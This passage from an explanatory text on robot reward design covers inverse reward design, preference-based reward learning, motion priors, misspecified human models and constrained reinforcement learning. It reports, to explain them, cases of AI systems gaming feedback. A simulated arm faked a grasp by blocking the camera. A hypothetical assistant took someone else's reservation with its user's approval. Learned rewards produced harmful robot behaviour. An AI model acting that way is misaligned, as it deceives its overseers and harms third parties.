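### Asking the designer

A worst-case planner avoids anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would like, such as a giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They suggest that the robot should ask its designer questions. In the lava example, always taking the detour earns −8. If the robot could first ask what a lava square is worth, it would take the detour in the bad case and the shortcut in the other two. It would then earn (−8 − 3 + 7)/3, or about −1.3 on average, an improvement of nearly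 7 points.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) turned reward design into a series of questions, in which the designer picks from a few reward functions the one that produces the best behaviour in training. Her answers give information about her second and third choices, which a finished reward does not reveal. In their example, Alice's flight-booking program correctly buys a $7 nonstop ticket, so she never notices that her reward ignores whether a flight is overnight. The program could instead offer two rewards, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime one. She chooses the second, which shows that avoiding the overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

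Comparisons like this can eventually rank all the candidates. If there are five reward functions, a perfectly reliable designer who names the best gives one of 5 possible answers, while a complete ranking is one of 120 possible orders.

The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[\text{answer} \mid w]\big]$$

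$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the program cannot predict Alice's answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if her preferences were known, so the program does not waste questions on options she finds equally good.

Mindermann and colleagues tried this on simulated flight choices and on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. With randomly chosen questions, small questions led to lower regret on new maps than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Choosing the questions by information gain helped further. They also tried asking the designer to adjust one weight while the others stayed fixed, which worked well and may be easier for people to answer.

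However, a program answered the questions instead of people. It generated the answers from the same model of designers that the inference used, with the same value of $\beta$, so the model was correct by construction. The questions also cover only behaviour in the training environment, so if the training map has no lava, no question can reveal the lava weight.

### Proposing roads where the reward may fail

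The robot needs a new environment to learn about lava. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, wrote a program that proposes such environments. The designer writes a reward for the first few environments, and the program infers a posterior over what she intends. It then searches a large set of environments for the one where her next reward would be most informative. She revises her reward to work there, and the process repeats. Her revision would add no information in an environment where all the likely objectives call for the same behaviour, so the program tends to propose ones where the current reward may be wrong.

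He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among two other vehicles and two traffic cones. Its reward had six weighted features, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. They compared their method with choosing scenes at random and with a rule that picked the most crowded scenes. With simulated designers, their method produced better rewards for new roads than either alternative.

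The car crashed in one of the proposed scenes, a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. It often behaved well in crowded scenes, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with the problems there. A designer looking for hard cases would probably have started with those crowded scenes.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. He and Dragan counted faults from a list of seven, including collisions and speeding. The experts' rewards led to the fewest faults on new roads when the program had chosen the environments by information gain. The program also found scenes where the car narrowly missed something without committing any fault on the list. The failure search by Uesato and colleagues would not have found these, because it needs a definition of failure in advance.

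If such a scene shows that the reward lacks a feature, the designer can add one. The program then uses all her earlier rewards to infer the new weight along with the old ones. However, it can propose only environments that its generator can produce, so it can't propose a scene with lava unless lava is among the possible terrains.

The search also takes a lot of computation. In each round, the program considered 500 possible objectives in 64 candidate environments, so it had to solve 32,000 planning problems. This took only four minutes because the car planned just ten steps ahead and a fast simulator solved hundreds of problems at once. Solving them one at a time, at the speed He and Dragan report, would have taken about three and a half hours.

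The method takes far more computation with reinforcement learning, because finding the best behaviour for one objective can mean training a policy. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes. At that rate, training 32,000 policies would take 11 months on one machine. He and Dragan call this direct approach intractable, and suggest that learned planners might speed up the inference. Until the inference can be made faster, the method suits robots that plan with a known model better than robots that learn by trial and error.

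### When the inference is confidently wrong

More computation would not help if none of the candidate objectives is close to the intended one. Suppose lava looks exactly like dirt to the robot's sensors. Every list of weights then gives lava and dirt the same value, so a worst-case planner drives onto lava without detecting any uncertainty. Likewise, a delivery robot with no feature for blocking a wheelchair user's path cannot represent uncertainty about how much that matters.

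Mindermann and colleagues saw a version of this in their experiments. When the true reward depended on combinations of features but the inference allowed only simple weighted sums, the program ended up with very little uncertainty about the reward but did badly on new maps. Including combinations in the inference fixed the problem, even though the designer's questions still used simple sums. But the researchers knew which combinations to include because they had written the true reward.

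The model of the designer can also be wrong. Under the model, she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and her reward works reasonably well in training. Suppose the penalty for grass should be 3, but Alice writes 1 by mistake and does not notice the robot crossing the lawn. With $\beta = 1$, the robot becomes 99.7% sure that the correct penalty is 1. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 reduces this to 61%, but then the robot also learns less from a correct reward. Its confidence after the original, correct reward would fall from 89% to 59%.

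Most participants in the study by Booth and colleagues made the same mistake of scoring situations by how good they seemed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover systematic errors like this.

Designers can also be wrong about the robot or its surroundings. Alice might write no penalty for wet floors because she believes the robot's tyres grip well. The inference assumes she knew how the robot would behave in the training environment, so it would draw the wrong conclusion from the missing penalty. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) argues that when the designer's beliefs about the task differ from the robot's actual situation, there may be no single true reward that fits both. Its method instead uses what the designer expects the robot to do.

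### Larger problems since 2025

Inverse reward design appears to have rarely been applied directly to large robot-learning problems. Researchers working on larger simulations have mostly replaced its computationally demanding inference with something simpler. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, still uses the method's starting point, modelling the true reward as unknown and the written reward as an approximation of it.

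Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction to it from comparisons between trajectories. They note that inverse reward design needs a written reward that already leads to nearly the best behaviour, which is not the case in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations by Pan and colleagues. In the traffic simulation, the written reward leads cars to block an on-ramp, and a robot using inverse reward design would take the blocked ramp as evidence of what the designer wanted.

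Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the worst-case planning. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they assume that the written reward correlates with the true one over the behaviour of some base policy. They then train a robot to do as well as possible under the worst reward that has this correlation. If $x$ is the rise in the proxy score in standard deviations, $r$ the correlation and $\chi^2$ the divergence from the base policy, the true reward must rise by at least

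$$r\,x - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - x^2}$$

standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, a rise of 1 and a divergence of 1, this guarantees an improvement of 0.8, compared with 0.5 from the formula by Laidlaw and colleagues. With a divergence of 4 the two guarantees are almost the same, at about −0.24 and −0.25. The formula does not apply if the robot does things that the base policy never does, because the true reward there could be anything.

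Liu and colleagues tested the method on the same five problems that Laidlaw and colleagues used, which included traffic but no physical robot. Their policies had better worst-case scores than those from the earlier method and stayed competitive on the true reward. The designer still has to choose a correlation without knowing the true reward, and a low value makes the robot more cautious.

To keep the worst case realistic, the researchers also tried a version that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, as inverse reward design does. In the traffic and pandemic tests, it did best when the worst-case reward used the same features as the written one. It did worse when they graded it on features the written reward had left out.

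## Can people show or judge the behaviour they want instead of writing a reward?

Inverse reward design still needs somebody to write a reward, and for some behaviour even a rough version is hard to write. Few people could write a formula for a backflip, but most could say which of two attempts looks more like one. A program can learn a reward function from such judgements, or from people's own movements, and then train the robot on it. The learned reward is still a proxy, and because it is usually a neural network, its mistakes are harder to find by inspection than a missing term in a formula.

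### Learning a reward from comparisons

Suppose a person watches two short clips of a robot, $A$ and $B$, and says which is better. To learn from the answer, the program needs a rule that connects it to a reward function. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $\hat R(A)$ is the total predicted reward over clip $A$, the probability that the person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \hat R(A)}{\exp \hat R(A) + \exp \hat R(B)}$$

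The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. If they are equal, it is 50%. A lead of 1 point raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. The program adjusts the reward function to make people's answers as probable as possible.

Take the delivery robot, and suppose its predicted reward is a weighted sum of the metres it advances and the steps it takes on wet floor. The weights start at 1 and 0. In clip $A$ the robot advances 2 metres on dry floor, and in clip $B$ it advances 3 metres but takes two wet steps. The predicted totals are 2 and 3, so the model gives $A$ only a 27% chance, but the person chooses $A$. The program then changes the weights by

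$$\Delta w = \alpha\,\big(1 - P(A \succ B)\big)\,\big(\phi(A) - \phi(B)\big)$$

where $\phi$ lists a clip's features and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight on wet steps changes by 0.1 × 0.73 × (0 − 2) = −0.15, and the weight on progress by 0.1 × 0.73 × (2 − 3) = −0.07. The predicted chance of $A$ rises from 27% to 35%.

The update starts to penalise water, but it also lowers the weight on progress, because the preferred clip happened to contain less progress. The person's answer did not show which difference mattered to them. A comparison between two dry clips would help correct the weight on progress. Without enough such comparisons, the reward can depend on features that merely accompanied good behaviour.

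Comparisons between clips of equal length also cannot determine whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step, because it would raise or lower both clips' totals by the same amount. The constant matters if runs can end early. A large positive one would encourage the robot to prolong a run, and a large negative one would encourage it to end the run by falling over.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

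*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this model to simulated robots and video games, using neural networks for both the reward and the policy. The policy acts in the simulator and learns to maximise the predicted reward. Meanwhile, the program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person can choose one clip, call them equal or decline to compare them. The program refits the reward network to all the answers so far, and the policy keeps learning with the updated reward.

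People sometimes answer carelessly, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random. Without this assumption, if the network scores two clips 10 points apart, the formula gives the wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and refitting would distort the reward to explain a single mistake. The assumption raises that probability to 5%.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the tasks' own rewards. People usually took three to five seconds per comparison. For a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked better than comparisons a program made using the task's reward, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer an upright robot.

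The backflip had no existing reward. The researchers answered 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and from these a simulated one-legged robot learned to flip repeatedly and land upright. The robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the process, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly. This is weak evidence about other people's preferences, because the researchers who judged the flips had also answered the comparisons.

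Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked badly. In the video game Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The reward network had learned from early play, so its rewards were wrong for later play.

Comparing clips throughout training does not help if the clips mislead the evaluators. One simulated arm was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators could not judge depth from the video, so OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives a similar, invented example. A software assistant cannot find a free table at a restaurant, so it replaces someone else's reservation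 with its user's. The user approves because they see only that they have a reservation.

### What demonstrations and corrections reveal

A person can also demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning then looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is better than the alternatives. It usually assumes that people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. This extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to every possible trajectory.

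A demonstration can reveal much more about what a person wants than a comparison can. If there are 1,000 possible routes, one demonstration can supply up to about 10 bits of information, while choosing the better of two clips supplies at most one. But the person has to be able to do the task, which Christiano and colleagues note is difficult when a robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's.

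A person can also correct a robot by physically pushing it off its planned path. Suppose an arm is carrying coffee over a laptop and somebody pushes it aside. The program can compare the new path with the planned one and shift the reward weights towards the features of the new path, much as it does after a comparison. Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan published work on learning from such contact in 2017. The push shows how the plan should change, but not what the best path would be. It may also have lifted the arm, and a single push doesn't show whether the person meant to change the height too.

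### Recorded motion as a style reward

Recordings can show a robot how to move without showing it the task. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, developed a method called adversarial motion priors for animated characters, which adds a learned style reward to a simple task reward:

$$r = w^G r^G + w^S r^S$$

The task reward $r^G$ might score progress towards a target. The style reward $r^S$ comes from a discriminator, a neural network $D$ that receives two successive states of the body and learns to output 1 if they come from the recordings and −1 if they come from the character:

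$$\min_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[(D(s,s') - 1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(D(s,s') + 1)^2\big]$$

The character then earns

$$r^S = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D(s,s') - 1)^2\big]$$

If a movement has probability $p$ in the recordings and $q$ in the character's behaviour, the discriminator's best output is $(p-q)/(p+q)$. A movement that never occurs in the recordings scores −1 and earns no reward. One that is equally common in both scores 0 and earns 0.75, and one that is three times as common in the recordings earns 0.94. The character earns most by making more of the movements that are rarer in its behaviour than in the recordings, and the discriminator keeps learning as the character improves. Nobody has to write down what makes a movement look natural. The full training objective also includes a penalty that keeps the discriminator's output from changing sharply around the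 recorded movements. Training was unstable without it.

A simulated humanoid given separate recordings of walking and punching learned to walk to a target and punch it, although no recording showed both. The recordings can also limit what a character learns. On a task with target speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second, a humanoid with only walking clips could not reach the higher speeds and earned 46% of the maximum task return, compared with 90% when the clips included jogging and running. A humanoid given a recording of a front flip failed to imitate it and instead learned to shuffle forwards, which kept it from falling. Peng and colleagues warn that a policy given many kinds of movement may copy only a few of them.

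In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Escontrela, Peng and colleagues tried the method on a physical A1, the same model of four-legged robot that learned its gaits from an energy penalty. They used 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German shepherd, adapted to the robot's body. The task reward had two terms, one for following a commanded velocity and one for following a commanded rate of turn. The style reward replaced 13 hand-written terms from an existing reward, such as penalties for collisions, jerky actions and large contact forces.

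The table compares the three options in simulation. The cost of transport is mechanical power divided by weight times speed, so lower is better.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Cost, dog recordings | Cost, 13 hand-written terms | Cost, task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The robot trained with only the task reward vibrated its feet against the ground, which the researchers considered too violent to try on the real machine. It still matched three of the four commanded speeds at least as closely as the others did. The robot trained on dog recordings used 21% to 32% less energy than the one trained with hand-written reward terms. On the physical A1, the controller trained on dog recordings changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second.

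These results show that a few seconds of recording can replace a lot of tuning for a robot built like a dog. Escontrela and colleagues did not test a reward with only an energy penalty added, so we don't know whether the recording was better than a well-chosen penalty.

Humanoid projects in 2025 and 2026 have also used human motion, often by rewarding the robot for closely following a particular movement, as in *ASAP*, *OmniRetarget* and *CLOT*. The reward can still be long, as *CLOT*'s is, and some projects, including one by Seo and colleagues, still describe the style by hand.

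A robot trained to follow a clip generally copies the movement more closely than one trained with a motion prior. In tests by Peng and colleagues, following a clip gave the smaller error for 18 of 20 movements. But a person or another program has to choose which clip the robot follows at each moment. With a motion prior, the robot learns that choice during training, so this method is more useful when the task needs a combination of movements that no single recording contains.

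### Accurate predictions and bad policies

*Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences* is Dragan's talk abstract about applying lessons from robotics to large AI models. Dragan suggests that learned rewards fail for two reasons: some misleading features are easier to learn than the ones that matter, and programs misinterpret human feedback.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied misleading features in three simulated tasks: moving a simple arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. They trained a reward network for each task on 52,326 comparisons. A program made these comparisons using the true reward, so human error could not cause any failures. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

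| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward gave the bad policy trained on it a higher score than the good one, so poor optimisation does not explain the difference. Testing the reward on new comparisons had not revealed the problem, because those comparisons came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training data.

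In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training runs. Let $x$ be the spoon's position in centimetres, with 0 at the mouth and negative values in front of it. Across the training runs, a reward equal to $x$ ranks positions almost exactly as the correct reward $-|x|$ does. But 20 cm behind the mouth, the correct reward is −20, while the learned reward is +20, higher than the 0 it gives at the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

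The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Even a small weight can greatly distort the reward if the robot can make the feature very large. For example, if the weight is 0.1 and training speeds never exceed 5, speed adds at most 0.5 to the reward during training, but it adds 20 when the robot reaches a speed of 200.

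*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure reward confusion. The reward is wrong, so even a perfect learner would behave badly. The CoinRun agent's failure to pursue the coin was similar, but that agent learned the wrong aim from a correct reward.

Removing irrelevant features improved reaching almost in proportion to the number removed, but it did not help with feeding, where the network had misused a relevant feature. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but success at scratching stayed near zero.

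Tien and colleagues also simulated people who make mistakes, using a model based on Lee, Smith and colleagues' *B-Pref* (2021). When answers were noisy as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the learned reward predicted new comparisons at least as well as one trained on perfect answers, but policies trained on it did far worse. In another test, they hid information about the food from the reward network. The robot then brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network had that information. The reward network needed the information even though the policy did not, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

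The researchers tried to keep the policy near the training data by penalising unfamiliar behaviour, but performance got worse because the robot exploited the penalty too. Laidlaw and colleagues later had more success with a similar penalty in other simulations, so whether it works may depend on the details. Unlike in the backflip experiment, Tien and colleagues made all the comparisons in the table before training the policy. If a person had kept comparing new clips, they would probably have seen the spoon behind the patient's head and rejected that behaviour.

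### When people do not choose as the model assumes

Even with good clips and the right features, the program can infer the wrong reward from people's answers. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option and make random mistakes more often when the options are close. In her 2023 talk, Dragan called this assumption useful but "completely wrong". She treated it as a source of misalignment, because a robot can competently optimise a reward that its designers inferred incorrectly.

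Suppose a person who plans only four steps ahead steers a robot to a nearby reward of 3 and misses a reward of 10 further away. A noisily rational person who knew about both would choose the smaller one about once in 1,100 times. A program that assumes the person is noisily rational would therefore infer that the nearby reward is probably worth about as much as the distant one, or more. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested biases of this kind in small random worlds and a driving simulation. Always assuming noisy rationality did far more harm than the biases did when the program modelled them correctly.

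The program can also be wrong about which options a person had, a problem studied in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). For example, if a joystick cannot move a robot arm diagonally, a program that doesn't know this could infer that the person dislikes diagonal paths.

Nobody has a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong.

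The proof changes the human's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. Suppose actions range from 0 to 1, and under one possible reward the human chooses actions within a range of width $10^{-15}$ a billion times more often than the model predicts. This moves only about a millionth of the probability, so the human and the model are almost indistinguishable. But if the recorded action lies in that range, it is a billion times stronger evidence for that reward than the program calculates.

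Real people are unlikely to have such a bias at precisely the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues therefore also proved a more encouraging result. If $\theta^*$ is the true list of reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the assumed model $\tilde\pi$ is from the human's real behaviour $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations the human encounters. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the probability of an action depends on the reward. If $c$ is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, so a typical error is at most 0.2. Halving that bound would mean cutting the divergence to a quarter.

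The result requires the probabilities to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this condition fails, and Dragan said in 2023 that the condition is probably not quite true of people.

The guarantee can also be too loose to use. The researchers give a formula that limits the divergence when a person discounts the future more heavily than the program assumes. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.9 for the person where the program assumes 0.99, the limit is 900, which is too large to guarantee anything useful about the reward.

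Their experiments were more reassuring than this calculation. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, in which a player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assumed model of the player more like the imitation, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily, and no small error in the model led to a terrible reward. But the program had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. The experiments provide little evidence about rewards with thousands of parameters or about comparisons between clips.

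### Better models, questions and features

Designers can respond by improving the model of the person. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which a program inferred the reward more accurately by also learning people's mistaken beliefs about how a machine moves. To do this, designers need some idea of the type of mistake. Dragan said in her 2023 talk that she had made little progress in modelling people after years of trying, and that she hoped what large AI models have learned about human behaviour would help.

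Choosing better questions can resolve uncertainty about the reward without a new model of the person. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks on different samples of people's answers, then asked about the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement is only a rough guide to how informative an answer will be, and the researchers suggested choosing questions by the expected value of the information instead. Mindermann and colleagues did something similar for questions about written rewards, though with simulated designers. A designer using such methods also can't ask about a difference that none of the available clips shows.

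People can also say directly which features matter. Telling the program to ignore the arm's speed immediately settles a question that thousands of comparisons left unclear. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network was enough. Success rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a feature recording whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement, which the network had failed to learn to detect from positions and forces.

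Asking about features could also help designers find what they forgot. Someone who sees the delivery robot block a wheelchair user could point out the problem, and the designers could then add a sensor reading or a detector for it. If the reward network had no information about the wheelchair, more comparisons from people or from a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, would not be enough.

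## When do hard limits work better than more reward terms?

Even when designers know which features matter, they have to choose a weight for each one, and some requirements cannot be expressed as a weight. A building manager might accept slips on at most 6% of a delivery robot's trips, or want the robot never to enter a certain room. If slipping is only penalised, the robot will accept slips whenever the reward it gains outweighs the penalty, and the designer finds out how often that happens only after training.

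### Setting a limit instead of a price

Suppose again that the wet route returns 6 and the dry detour 2, and that the robot slips on 30% of wet crossings. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each slip, crossing is better when $6 - 0.3\lambda > 2$, or $\lambda < 13.3$. The robot therefore always crosses if the penalty is below 13.3, slipping on 30% of its trips, and always takes the detour if the penalty is higher. No penalty reliably produces a slip rate of 6%. But a robot that crossed on one trip in five would slip on 6% of trips and return 2.8 on average before any penalty, compared with 2 for always taking the detour.

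In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer states the limit directly:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \quad\text{for every } k$$

Each $C_k$ is a cost, such as 1 for a slip and 0 otherwise. $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is the total cost that the policy can expect, and $d_k$ is the most the designer will accept. A common way to solve the problem is to combine the reward and the limits in one formula, the Lagrangian:

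$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

The multipliers $\lambda_k$ act as penalty weights, but the algorithm sets them. While the policy learns to raise $\mathcal{L}$, the algorithm repeatedly updates each multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k)\big)$$

The penalty rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

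With a limit of 0.06, a step size of 10 and a starting penalty of 0, the robot crosses at first. It exceeds the limit by 0.24, so the penalty rises by 2.4 per round. After six rounds the penalty reaches 14.4, and the robot switches to the detour. The penalty then falls by 0.6 per round until it drops below 13.3 and the robot crosses again. From then on, the robot crosses one round in five, and its slip rate averages 6%.

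A single policy that did this would have to choose its route at random. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a constrained problem may have no deterministic best policy, whereas an ordinary problem always has one.

The limit is also easier to reuse than the penalty. In a building where the robot slips on 10% of crossings, the break-even penalty is 40 instead of 13.3, but the manager's limit is still 6%.

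### Three requirements and 343 training runs

Roy and colleagues measured how hard it is to find suitable weights by hand. They trained a simulated video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. The policies trained with all seven weights met the requirement, and many also navigated well.

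The researchers then required the character to stay out of lava 99% of the time and tried seven weights for each of the two penalties, or 49 combinations. Only two combinations met both requirements and produced good navigation. When they also required the character to have energy left 99% of the time, none of the 343 combinations of weights for the three penalties worked.

An engineer would probably search more cleverly, and a finer grid might have contained a solution. But each new requirement multiplied the number of combinations by seven, while a constrained method needs only one more limit per requirement. Roy and colleagues defined each cost as 1 when the unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, so each limit is the largest share of time the behaviour may occur, which the designer can choose before training.

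When the researchers imposed five limits, including limits on speed and on time off the ground, the character met all of them but failed completely to reach the goal. The multipliers for the limits had left the main reward with little influence. They therefore added a sixth requirement, to reach the goal in at least 99% of runs, and the character then met all six requirements. It learned faster when the algorithm also applied the multiplier for this requirement to the main reward, which gave guidance along the way. The method also worked in a larger game world with four limits and a required success rate of 80%, although training took up to 50 million steps instead of 10 million.

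### Eleven limits for seven legged robots

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) replaced most of a walking reward with limits in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. They kept three reward terms, for following a commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. They expressed their other requirements as 11 limits, some on how often an event happens and others on the average of a physical quantity. The table shows five of these limits, with simulated results for a four-legged robot called Raibo and the humanoid Atlas.

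| Requirement | Raibo: limit | Raibo: result | Atlas: limit | Atlas: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles outside their range | at most 2.5% | 1.5% | at most 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Contact with anything but the feet | at most 2.5% | 0.2% | at most 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Feet out of step with the chosen gait | at most 25% | 16% | at most 25% | 12% |
| Average sliding speed at contact points (m/s) | at most 0.2 | 0.15 | at most 0.5 | 0.35 |
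| Average height of a lifted foot (m) | at least 0.07 | 0.11 | at least 0.15 | 0.17 |

Kim and colleagues added the term $\log(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi))/t$ to the objective for each limit, with $t = 100$, instead of using multipliers. When the remaining margin is $m$, increasing the cost lowers the objective at a rate of $1/(tm)$. The rate is 0.01 when the margin is 1, and 1 when the margin is 0.01, so a limit has little influence until the robot gets close to it. The logarithm is undefined once the robot exceeds the limit, as an untrained robot usually does. The algorithm therefore temporarily sets such a limit just above the robot's current cost and tightens it as the robot improves.

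The researchers trained seven robots weighing 11 to 135 kg, six with four legs plus Atlas, and the only reward weight they changed between robots was the one on torque. They also had to adjust some limits to each robot's size, and they set Atlas's hip range after watching videos of it walking. They ran the policies on two physical robots. During 25 minutes of outdoor walking, Raibo's joint angles, speeds and torques were outside their allowed ranges 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2% of the time, and the limit for each was 2.5%.

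Kim and colleagues specified three reward terms and 11 limits, which is more than the 12 terms in the conventional reward they used for comparison. But the limits have physical meanings that carry over to other robots. The researchers tuned both versions for Raibo and then applied them to Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy. With the conventional reward, Anymal C followed commands poorly because the sizes of the reward terms had changed with the robot's body. For example, the penalty for straying from its usual pose had become too weak. With the limits, Anymal C followed commands about as well as Raibo had.

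On Raibo itself, the conventional reward gave a smaller tracking error than the version with limits, 0.36 compared with 0.50. The difference came mostly from the formula for the tracking reward. With a similar formula and new weights, the version with limits reached 0.37.

In a simpler demonstration, Kim and colleagues corrected three faults in a simulated robot: body contact, sliding feet and the wrong gait. This took nine rounds of training with penalties, but only three with limits, one per fault. When using penalties, they tried weights of 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000 for sliding alone, and the later gait penalty made sliding slightly worse again. They ran both versions themselves and changed the penalties in large jumps, so the demonstration doesn't show how much time other engineers would save.

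Torque appears both in the reward and among the limits. The designer knows a motor's maximum torque in advance, so it is natural to set it as a limit. Below that maximum, less torque is still better, but the designer has to weigh it against following commands, so torque is also in the reward. Choosing a limit can also take some experimentation. Kim and colleagues set their limits on sliding and unwanted body motion after looking at values recorded during training.

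### Tasks that need a memory

Some requirements concern the order of events. Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen and then a bathroom, each with a red or a blue cloth. For hygiene, it must use different cloths, but either may go to either room. Let $K$ be the reward for a choice in the kitchen and $B$ the reward for a choice in the bathroom. Then

$$(K_{\text{red}} + B_{\text{blue}}) + (K_{\text{blue}} + B_{\text{red}}) = (K_{\text{red}} + B_{\text{red}}) + (K_{\text{blue}} + B_{\text{blue}})$$

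The left side is the sum of the returns of the two acceptable plans, and the right side is the sum for the two unacceptable ones. Because the sums are equal, no choice of rewards can make both acceptable plans score higher than both unacceptable ones.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no suitable reward, even when the reward can take any value in any situation. One example is requiring a robot to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also provide an efficient algorithm that, for a small, fully known world, either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. In tests on randomly generated worlds and tasks, there was often no suitable reward. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that works in all of them.

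*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that the result covers rewards that depend on the same description of the state as the robot's dynamics. A designer can therefore avoid the problem by including in the state which cloth the robot used last. If it doesn't matter which cloth goes where, the designer can also assign the red one to the kitchen.

Another solution is to limit the robot to using each cloth at most once per round, which leaves only the two acceptable plans. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward signals together can always single out a chosen set of policies, provided the policies are not random. Randomness matters because a robot that chooses a cloth by coin toss in each room also uses each cloth once on average, but uses the same cloth in both rooms half the time.

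Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a general way to add the necessary memory. A reward machine is a short list of stages, with rules for moving between them when certain events occur. For the instruction "visit A, then B, and never enter C", it could look like this:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
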